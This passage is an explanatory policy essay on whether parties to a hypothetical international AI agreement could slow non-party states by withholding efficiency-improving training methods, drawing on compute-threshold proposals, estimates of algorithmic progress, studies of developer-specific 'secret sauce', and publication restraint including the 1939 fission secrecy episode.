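# Restricting the spread of efficiency-improving AI know-how to states outside an agreement

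## What efficiency know-how is and why an agreement might try to contain it

Efficiency know-how is the methods, code, data recipes and practical skill that let an AI developer reach a given capability with less computation. It matters to arms control because the most detailed proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI work by limiting computing hardware. Training an advanced system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are made in a handful of factories, and inspectors can in principle find and count the chips but not the methods. If researchers keep finding ways to train the same system with fewer chips, a state outside the agreement (a non-party) needs fewer of them every year to build what the parties have given up. The parties may want to slow it down by keeping the methods to themselves. No agreement of this kind is in force, so the idea is untested.

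### Computation, weights and algorithmic progress

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, stresses that the network learns its abilities from data and that engineers do not write them in by hand.

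Training computation is the total arithmetic done in all this adjusting, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, was that of the model Grok 4, which the group put at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard shows the training computation of frontier language models growing fivefold a year, and lists the largest known data centre as having the capacity of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick). A finished model needs far less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, and notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Training is therefore the stage at which a dangerous project is large enough to detect.

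Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express a model's performance, *p*, as *f*(*b*), where *b* is the computation budget and *f* is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how well current methods turn computation into performance. As methods improve, the same budget yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Reaching a given level of performance also takes a smaller budget. They call this the access effect, because it lets in developers whose budgets were previously too small.

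Algorithmic progress usually refers to the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability. At a rate of 3× a year, the same capability needs a third as much computation one year later. Published estimates range from 3× to 60× a year and include the effect of better training data.

### Why a limit on chips wears out

The fullest draft of an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher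 and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit could reach the monitored range in about a week but would be impractical for reaching the forbidden one.

If methods became 3× more efficient each year, the low end of the estimates, then after four years a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2×10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Barnett concludes that the parties must keep lowering the ceiling on training in monitored facilities and must also worry about ever smaller unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks controlling AI through computation would probably be infeasible.

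Progress can also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. Inspectors could adapt to a predictable 3× improvement each year, but a jump like the transformer's might come with little warning. It would also take effect quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can use a better training method in their next run.

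A reasonable counterargument appears in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in means of enforcing rules. It holds that the same advances usually make the largest training runs more productive too. The frontier rises as the cost of matching older capabilities falls, so governing the moving frontier will probably be enough, without defending an old threshold forever. This argument relies on the performance effect, and it works as long as the frontier keeps moving. An agreement like MIRI's would hold its parties at a fixed ceiling while a non-party caught up. Pilz and colleagues observe that leaders lose their advantage as performance nears a natural ceiling, and a ceiling set by treaty should have much the same effect. The case for containing know-how is therefore much stronger for agreements that halt development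 than for those that only supervise it.

### What RAND counts as an insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most careful description of what the parties would be protecting. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make an AI system markedly better in some way its developers care about, such as efficiency, capability or ease of deployment. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and chips, as well as general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. The definition is somewhat wider than efficiency know-how because it includes improvements that save no computation.

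They sort insights by the stage at which a developer uses them:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights** improve the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. An example is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022. Developers had been spending extra computation mostly on larger networks; the Chinchilla researchers found that the network and its training data should grow in step, which gives a better model for the same computation.
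- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that phase, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.
- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. In speculative decoding, a small fast model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them.

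Pretraining insights bear most directly on a limit on training runs, but post-training and inference insights also matter to a treaty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams can apply post-training and inference methods to publicly available models without the resources for a full training run. A state outside the agreement could do the same with a downloaded model and a few chips.

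### What makes an insight hard to keep

According to RAND, four properties determine how exposed an insight is. The first is size, since a few lines of pseudocode are easier to memorise or smuggle out than a complicated engineering system. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A technique that every engineer must apply can be leaked by more people than one that a small team can keep to itself. The third is the medium, which may be source code, a design document, a slide for the company's leadership or an expert's memory, and which determines the kind of theft to expect. The fourth is observability, meaning whether outsiders can work the insight out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, whereas any competitor could notice the idea of a model that reasons at length before it answers.

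The insight's value to whoever gets it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. A halt would probably extend the shelf life of the parties' existing secrets, and with it the incentive to steal them, because fewer methods would go out of date with less research going on.

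The transformer's attention mechanism is an important advance that can be explained in a few sentences. For each word in a text, the model scores how relevant every other word is, then mixes in information from those words in proportion to their scores. That is most of the idea, and a capable engineer could build on it. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' expert workshop thought that an insight of this sort could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company's own end-to-end training pipeline is harder to leak because it may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief has to copy files, and security staff can watch for copying. But the pipeline's size gives only partial protection, because the same recipe is usually also described in internal documents, and the people who wrote it remember which choices worked even if they leave without the files.

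RAND sees no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is a judgement informed by some twenty experts and a literature scan, and nobody has a count of actual leaks to compare it with. An experimental study gives it some support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade to measure the savings from each. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the Chinchilla rebalancing and the move to the transformer from LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence. The exact share is uncertain because it extrapolates from models of at most 29 million parameters (individual weights) to systems thousands of times larger. But both changes can be described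 in a sentence or two, so a secrecy regime in the 2010s would have had to keep even such short descriptions from getting out.

### Holding an insight and holding the weights

Stealing a frontier model's weights gives the thief a working system the same day, while stealing a training method improves every model the thief later trains, on the thief's own hardware and for the thief's own purposes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this second benefit a "generative advantage" and illustrate it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who had obtained that technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have made each new generation of its own language models far more usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. The two kinds of asset overlap a little, since access to the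 weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

A training recipe is useful to a state with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A state without them can still sell the recipe to one that has them, or use it to close one particular gap. According to the RAND study, the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, with about a tenth of the computation and budget, partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek still needed a great many chips. It reported $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, but that figure left out the earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

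Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit grows with scale. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that pattern is general, the most important insights would help a non-party with few chips less than the headline rates of progress suggest. Restrictions on chips and on know-how would also reinforce each other, because a state kept short of hardware would gain less from any method that reached it.

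### Withholding, recalling and stopping

Talk of "controlling algorithms" tends to run together three aims that call for different measures and have very different prospects.

One aim is to keep new results from outsiders. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. They argue that where companies stopped publishing, advances spread only through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who changed jobs. An agreement could therefore still try to contain the unpublished methods that frontier developers hold, along with anything they discover later.

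An agreement cannot recover what outsiders already know. A state that doesn't join will still have everything published by the day the agreement takes effect, including the transformer, which is in textbooks. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and Scher and colleagues concede that their own research restrictions are harder to apply because relevant know-how is widely distributed in the private sector. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open question what anyone could do to limit the spread of a secret after its release. Such measures would at best limit the damage.

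The remaining aim is to stop the research itself, so that there are no new secrets to guard. The MIRI draft covers this and withholding in separate clauses. Each party must prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction, and must not share such research or help others with it, whether by publishing, teaching, funding or hosting. A government could achieve one aim without the other. It could let its laboratories continue in secret while withholding their results, or it could stop the research but leave years of unpublished recipes on poorly guarded servers.

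Neither duty binds a non-party, whose scientists remain free to work on whatever they like. The parties can, however, try to keep their own know-how from it through four kinds of control: restraint in publishing, classification and export-control law, limits on the movement of researchers, and secrecy inside the laboratories.

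## How much time withholding methods could buy

The four controls would at best slow a non-party down. The length of the delay depends on how far the non-party's computing power falls short of what a given capability requires, how fast its methods improve, and how much of that improvement comes from the parties. Intelligence services can estimate the shortfall by counting chips, but the speed of progress is much harder to estimate.

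### From falling costs to a lag

Pilz and colleagues write the full version of their model in terms of money. An investment *i* buys a computation budget *b*(*i*) at current hardware prices, so performance is *f*(*b*(*i*)). For a constant investment, performance rises whenever chips get cheaper or methods get better. Together, these changes can cut costs very quickly. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

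In the paper's example, three developers work towards a hypothetical "Capability X". A large investor reaches it first, a company with a moderate budget some time later, and an individual last. The access effect allows each of them to reach it in turn, while the performance effect allows the large investor to advance further. The basic model assumes that all developers have the same methods, spend a constant amount and use only AI models they have trained themselves. An agreement to withhold know-how would deliberately break the assumption of equal methods.

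The model gives the order of arrival but no dates. A constant rate of progress supplies them. Suppose the first developer has just reached a capability with a training run of *R* FLOP, and the largest run a non-party can afford is *B* FLOP. Suppose also that the non-party's methods improve by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years the capability takes it only *R*/*g*^*t* FLOP. It catches up when that figure has fallen to *B*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

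lag = ln(*R*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

For example, suppose *R* is 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training run, and *B* is 10^24 FLOP, which about 130 H100s could perform in three months at the speeds the MIRI draft assumes. The non-party is then short by a factor of 100. The lag is 4.2 years if its methods improve 3× a year, two years at 10× a year, and 1.1 years at 60×.

Because the formula takes the logarithm of the shortfall, taking chips away from a non-party delays it less when methods improve faster. Cutting its computation by another factor of ten adds 2.1 years if methods improve 3× a year, one year at 10×, and less than seven months at 60×.

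### What withholding changes

Withholding methods lowers *g*. Improvements in methods roughly multiply, so it makes sense to measure each source's share of them on a log scale. Suppose methods improve 10× a year and half of that improvement, on a log scale, comes from work that the parties can keep to themselves. The non-party's methods then improve by the square root of ten, or about 3.2×, a year, and its lag doubles from two years to four. To get the same four-year lag by restricting chips, the parties would have to cut the non-party's computation a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP.

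In general, withholding a share *w* of the progress divides the lag by 1 − *w*, so each further share withheld adds more time than the last. In the example, going from no secrecy to withholding a quarter adds eight months, while going from a half to three quarters adds four years. A leaky regime would therefore achieve little, and a single leak could undo much of what a good one achieves. If an idea as big as the transformer, a roughly sevenfold gain, reached a non-party that was otherwise improving 3.2× a year, it would save the non-party 1.7 of the four years.

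The calculations so far hold the non-party's chips constant. Withholding methods works much less well against a state that can add chips. If the non-party's computation grows by a factor *h* each year, the denominator becomes ln(*g*) + ln(*h*). With computation doubling every year, the lag in the example is 1.5 years when the non-party gets all of the progress and 2.5 years when the parties withhold half, so withholding gains one year instead of two. A non-party could see some growth without spending more, because chips are improving. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If computation grew at that rate, withholding half of the progress would raise the lag from 1.7 years to three.

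The formula also assumes that both sides start with the same knowledge, but the leading developers already have unpublished methods. If these make them *s* times as efficient, the non-party needs *s* × *R* FLOP on the first day, and its lag grows by ln(*s*)/ln(*g*). A tenfold head start would add one year if efficiency improved 10× a year, or two years if the parties also withheld half of later progress. A thief who copied all the unpublished methods would eliminate this head start at once.

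The gap between the United States and China allows a rough check. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that the overall gap has probably not changed much over time. If the shortfall is tenfold, both sides' training runs grow 5× a year, and efficiency improves 10× a year, the lag is seven months. The exact match is partly luck, since efficiency gains of 3× and 60× a year would give lags of ten and five months, which are also within the observed range. The calculation is more useful for showing how much growth in chips helps a follower. With a constant stock of chips, closing the same tenfold shortfall would take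 a year if efficiency improved 10× a year.

### Sharing, withholding and stopping

The parties could keep sharing their methods, continue the research but keep their methods secret, or stop the research. Secrecy and stopping differ less in their effect on a non-party's prospects than one might expect.

If the parties share their methods, the non-party in the example reaches today's frontier after two years. With methods improving 10× and training runs growing 5× a year, however, the leaders' effective computation (actual computation multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows 50× a year, or 2,500-fold over those two years. If the parties withhold half of the progress in methods and keep advancing, the non-party needs four years to reach today's frontier and falls further behind in the meantime.

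Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a constant budget that still benefits from better chips and methods. It proves that the performance gap between them eventually closes if performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If there is no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants an AI agent to succeed reliably at tasks of a few hours will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, while one who wants it to handle ever longer tasks will keep preferring the bigger spender's.

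On a bounded measure, the poorer developer eventually catches up as long as it keeps improving, however slowly, so withholding would delay convergence but not prevent it. Many of the dangers an agreement would address seem to be bounded in this way. For example, a model either can or cannot guide a novice through designing a pathogen. If it can, a better model elsewhere helps only if somebody can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers could do this in cybersecurity, by finding vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

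If the parties stop the research, they have no new methods to leak and train no stronger models for others to copy. If the non-party's own scientists improve efficiency 3.2× a year, the lag is four years, the same as under perfect secrecy. Parties that kept working in secret would be far ahead by the end of those four years, but parties that had halted would have no lead left and the non-party could overtake them, so the lag is the whole margin of safety for a halt. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research, a matter for the treaty text, to restrain AI for more than a few months.

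A halt might also slow the non-party's own discoveries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats algorithmic progress as a result of the computation developers spend on experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. A non-party with a constant stock of chips would then find new methods ever more slowly, and its lag would be longer than the formula gives. The evidence is thin, because the paper tests only one prediction of the theory, a straight-line relation between the logarithms of computation and time horizon, on two families of models. This does not establish that progress stops without more computation, and some useful methods have come from small experiments.

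### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year. This is the standard historical estimate, and its 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3× to 1.8× a year. It comes from a statistical model fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each one's performance to its size, training data and date. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common.

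It also depends on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the result in either direction, because the developers with the most computation may also have the best methods. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author, called this objection potentially devastating and accepted that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. His review also gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for the 2024 estimate, recalculated on newer data.

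The retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal laboratories. They can account for a gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year, against the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues inferred. The lower figure leaves out better data and everything after pretraining, so it probably understates total progress. A related study by Gundlach and others, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises, estimated algorithmic progress from the falling price of using AI. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found progress of 3.22× a year for open models with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×). This measures the cost of running a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

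People inside the industry have given similar numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The similarity is less reassuring than it seems because some of the figures concern training and others concern the cost of use.

Recent models give much higher estimates. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025) estimates how fast the training computation needed to reach a given score falls, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median trend was a 16× fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60×. Scher's forecast for the next year was 20×, with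 an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The later one came seven and a half months after the earlier one and beat it with about an eleventh of the training computation.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the method is unreliable because its results vary so widely, with a slope of about 2× a year for one score and about 30,000× for another. He first suspected that two very inefficient models were producing the high rates, but withdrew that point after Scher removed them and still got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average. His other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, test questions end up in training data, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Shah still agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress,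 and he forecast about 13× for the next year.

In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, including progress after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He considers the evidence poor. A 2025 study in his table analysed recent models in three ways and got 6×, 10× and 20× a year. No estimate fully covers post-training, because developers publish too little about how much computation they spend on it.

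| Estimate | Method | Yearly rate | Lag when 100× short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining small models and extrapolating | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, models of 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.0 years (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI, median | Lines through record-holders, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
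| MIRI, weighted | The same | 60× | 1.1 years |

### Why followers move faster than the frontier

Scher's rates are so high partly because he measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is how much better methods contribute to capabilities that nobody has reached yet. The catch-up rate is the right one for the formula because a lag is the time it takes to catch up.

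Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower knows that the goal is attainable and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. In DistilBERT, an early example described in the Epoch AI review, a small language model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities and took only 3% of the computation to train. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, but a follower who can use somebody else's model doesn't have to repeat that training.

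Some of the catch-up rate therefore depends on access to the parties' models, and withholding methods would not affect that part. Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computation might keep up. Inventing better methods probably favours the richer side, which can run more experiments. Either side can copy the other's methods. Only distillation clearly favours the follower, and it is estimated to cut the computation needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. In the example with half the progress withheld, a single fivefold saving would shorten the four-year lag by 1.4 years.

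Open release is an even bigger exception. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. As long as developers keep releasing such models, a non-party can download a model with a given capability long before it could train one. The lag formula only matters for capabilities found solely in models whose weights the parties keep to themselves.

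### How much of the progress is already secret

The share of progress that the parties could withhold matters as much as the rate, and far less research exists on it. The best evidence is a study of what separates developers from one another. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training computation and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated the regression

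ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + β log(*C*) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is the training computation. The left-hand side stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where further gains are harder to see. The period effect captures progress common to all developers, called "shared" progress, and the developer effect captures what one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

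A tenfold increase in computation raises the left-hand side by β, or 0.79, so dividing an effect by β gives the equivalent increase in computation in powers of ten. At equal computation, models from the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, scored 0.69 higher than those from the first. Shared progress over the whole window was therefore equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. Over about a year and three quarters, that is a little over 3× a year, close to the historical estimate. However, all of this gain had appeared by the middle period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the period effect is smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

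The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its computation as small developers, taken as a group, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The widest gap was a factor of 61. Models from the same company also varied widely. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

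Secrets mattered much less at the frontier. Training computation grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, and scale accounts for 80–90% of the performance of such models. Secrets mattered more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% needed 10^23.1 FLOP at the start of 2023 and 10^21.4 by the end, a fiftyfold reduction. Shared progress contributed 0.7 on the regression's scale and the developers' own techniques 0.8, so each accounts for about half.

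The second result is the relevant one for a non-party, because a state with few chips is trying to reach an old capability with less computation. It suggests that half is a reasonable figure for the example above, and that companies are already withholding about that much without a treaty. Outsiders who had only the shared half would have seen the cost of a 15% score fall about sevenfold instead of fiftyfold. An agreement would then have to protect the half that is now secret from theft, leaks and departing staff, and it could also try to restrict some of the half that is now shared.

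The parties do not hold all of either half, the secret know-how or the shared progress. Three of the ten major developers in the study are Chinese, and Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods. The regression coefficients imply that 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, was about 23 times as efficient as the small developers and OpenAI about ten times, though the estimates are so uncertain that OpenAI might have had no advantage. If China stayed outside an agreement, much of the secret know-how and some of the shared progress would be outside too. The share that the parties could withhold therefore depends heavily on who joins, and half is probably optimistic unless nearly all the leading developers are in party states.

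Weaknesses in the data make the split uncertain. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the computation these models use while answering, so the study leaves out the main advance of the last six months it covers. For large closed models, they relied on outside estimates of size and training data. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which is hard to believe. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, scale was still the main driver of frontier performance, so the broad conclusion does not depend on the estimates.

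A more serious problem for policy is that "secret sauce" includes more than methods. A developer effect covers everything a company does better, including training on high-quality datasets and using larger models as teachers. The model at the end of the fiftyfold reduction is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The total excludes the computation for the larger model. A non-party that stole a full description of the process would still need a larger model to use as the teacher.

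Even if the parties could withhold half, the time they gained would depend on how fast methods were improving. Withholding half doubles the lag, so it adds as much time as the non-party would have needed anyway. Epoch AI's interval for the rate of progress runs from 2× to 50× a year. For a hundredfold shortfall, withholding half would add 6.6 years at the slowest rate, 1.2 years at the fastest, and two years at the central guess. The parties would therefore gain the least time from secrecy when methods were improving fastest, which is also when they would most want it.

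### Better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of the progress these studies measure. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter and rewrite it, add text written by other models, and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they care about. The Epoch AI review finds this persuasive, partly because changes in design seem too small to explain the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks have broadly similar designs.

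In experiments, the effect of any one dataset is much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the best new one was claimed to give a tenfold gain. Millidge himself thinks that true algorithmic advances have recently begun to matter more, for instance in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, though he adds that better data in the starting models also helped make this possible.

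A finished dataset can run to trillions of words, so it is harder to smuggle out than an idea, and a company can withhold it by not releasing it. But an agreement that covered only algorithms would leave data unrestricted. Outsiders can also produce good data without knowing anyone else's method, by asking a capable open model to write it.

### Gains that grow with scale

The lag formula assumes that an improvement gives everyone the same factor of gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines a new method's compute-equivalent gain as the computation the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the computation the new method needs. This gain is the same in small and large training runs if the method is scale-independent, but changes with the size of the run if the method is scale-dependent, as the transformer is.

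Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. Better activation functions, optimisers and similar components together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grows with scale, because a transformer's errors fall faster as computation increases. By extrapolating the two curves, they estimated this gain at about 77× for 2017 compute budgets and 352× for 2023 budgets. The Chinchilla rebalancing added another 3.7× at the 2023 scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a very small run, all algorithmic progress over about a decade may come to only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time.

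Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for performance that used to take 10^24 FLOP, four for 10^25 and eight for 10^26, and that the savings keep growing at this rate. A developer at the old frontier, with 10^26 FLOP, now gets results that used to take about 2×10^27, a twentyfold gain. A non-party with 10^24 FLOP gets what used to take 2.7×10^24, so the models it can train today are hardly better than before. The method does help the non-party by cutting the compute needed to match the old frontier to an eighth, but that is still 12.5 times what it has.

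Scale dependence also casts doubt on the historical rates as a guide to *g*. Developers' budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period, so they got larger and larger gains from the same few ideas. To isolate the effect, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers, because no new methods are introduced. The second comparison is the relevant one for a non-party that already uses transformers and cannot add chips. It would gain only from methods that are new to it, so its lag could be much longer than a rate of 3× or 10× implies.

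These estimates are very uncertain, because the experiments used very small models and modest changes in the measured slope of the LSTM curve would alter the totals considerably. The Epoch AI review also notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But if most of the gain does come from a few methods that work better at larger scale, a non-party could get more out of them just by adding chips, since those methods are already public. Secrecy rules would not prevent that, so the parties would have to rely on denying it chips.

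## Holding back publications

The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing are public because the companies that developed them published papers about them, as was normal in machine learning until a few years ago. Holding back publications is the mildest of the four controls. Researchers or their employers can do it without any new law, and the leading companies already do so for commercial reasons. An agreement would have to extend the practice to universities and to companies that gain from openness, and sustain it for years.

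### How methods circulate

A researcher with a new training method usually posts a preprint, a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and submits it to a conference, whose reviewers decide months later whether to accept it. Competitors act on the preprint in the meantime. Hagendorff (2019) writes in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that scientists also often share their complete source code on public platforms such as GitHub, so readers don't have to reconstruct what the paper leaves out.

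Hagendorff ranks degrees of openness, from sharing only a bare idea, through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and a trained model, to source code and a finished product. The fewer details researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The ranking suits harmful applications such as fake videos better than it suits efficiency know-how. A capable laboratory might have needed only the bare idea of attention, while it may learn little from a finished chatbot about how its makers trained it.

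Companies that release a model's weights often also publish a technical report, and some of these reports are close to a full recipe for training the model. DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, gives the size of the network (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments), the settings for each stage of training and the time the run took on 2,048 Nvidia chips. It also explains how DeepSeek saved computation by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The main omission is the training data, which it describes only in general terms. A non-party with enough chips would have to assemble its own training text but could copy most of the rest.

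### What the frontier developers already keep back

OpenAI's best-known early act of restraint was to delay releasing a model's weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator that it feared would make disinformation cheaper to produce, and released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime it looked for misuse and found very little, though Hagendorff points out that it could mostly see only what people were planning in public. OpenAI had published the method from the start, and other groups soon offered similar text generators, such as the Allen Institute's Grover, which could write fake news on any topic. An agreement to contain know-how would have had to make OpenAI withhold the method as well.

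In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test results but withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading American companies now publish benchmark scores and long accounts of their safety tests but few details of training, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for the large closed models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still releasing model weights with detailed reports that year.

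A treaty rule against publishing would therefore change little at OpenAI. It would mainly affect academic researchers and developers of open-weight models, and many of the most important of those developers are in China.

### Voluntary silence

In the simplest form of restraint, each researcher decides whether a result is too dangerous to publish. The best-documented attempt concerned nuclear fission, and *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs it from letters, telegrams and interviews. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether it did. On 2 February he wrote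 to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

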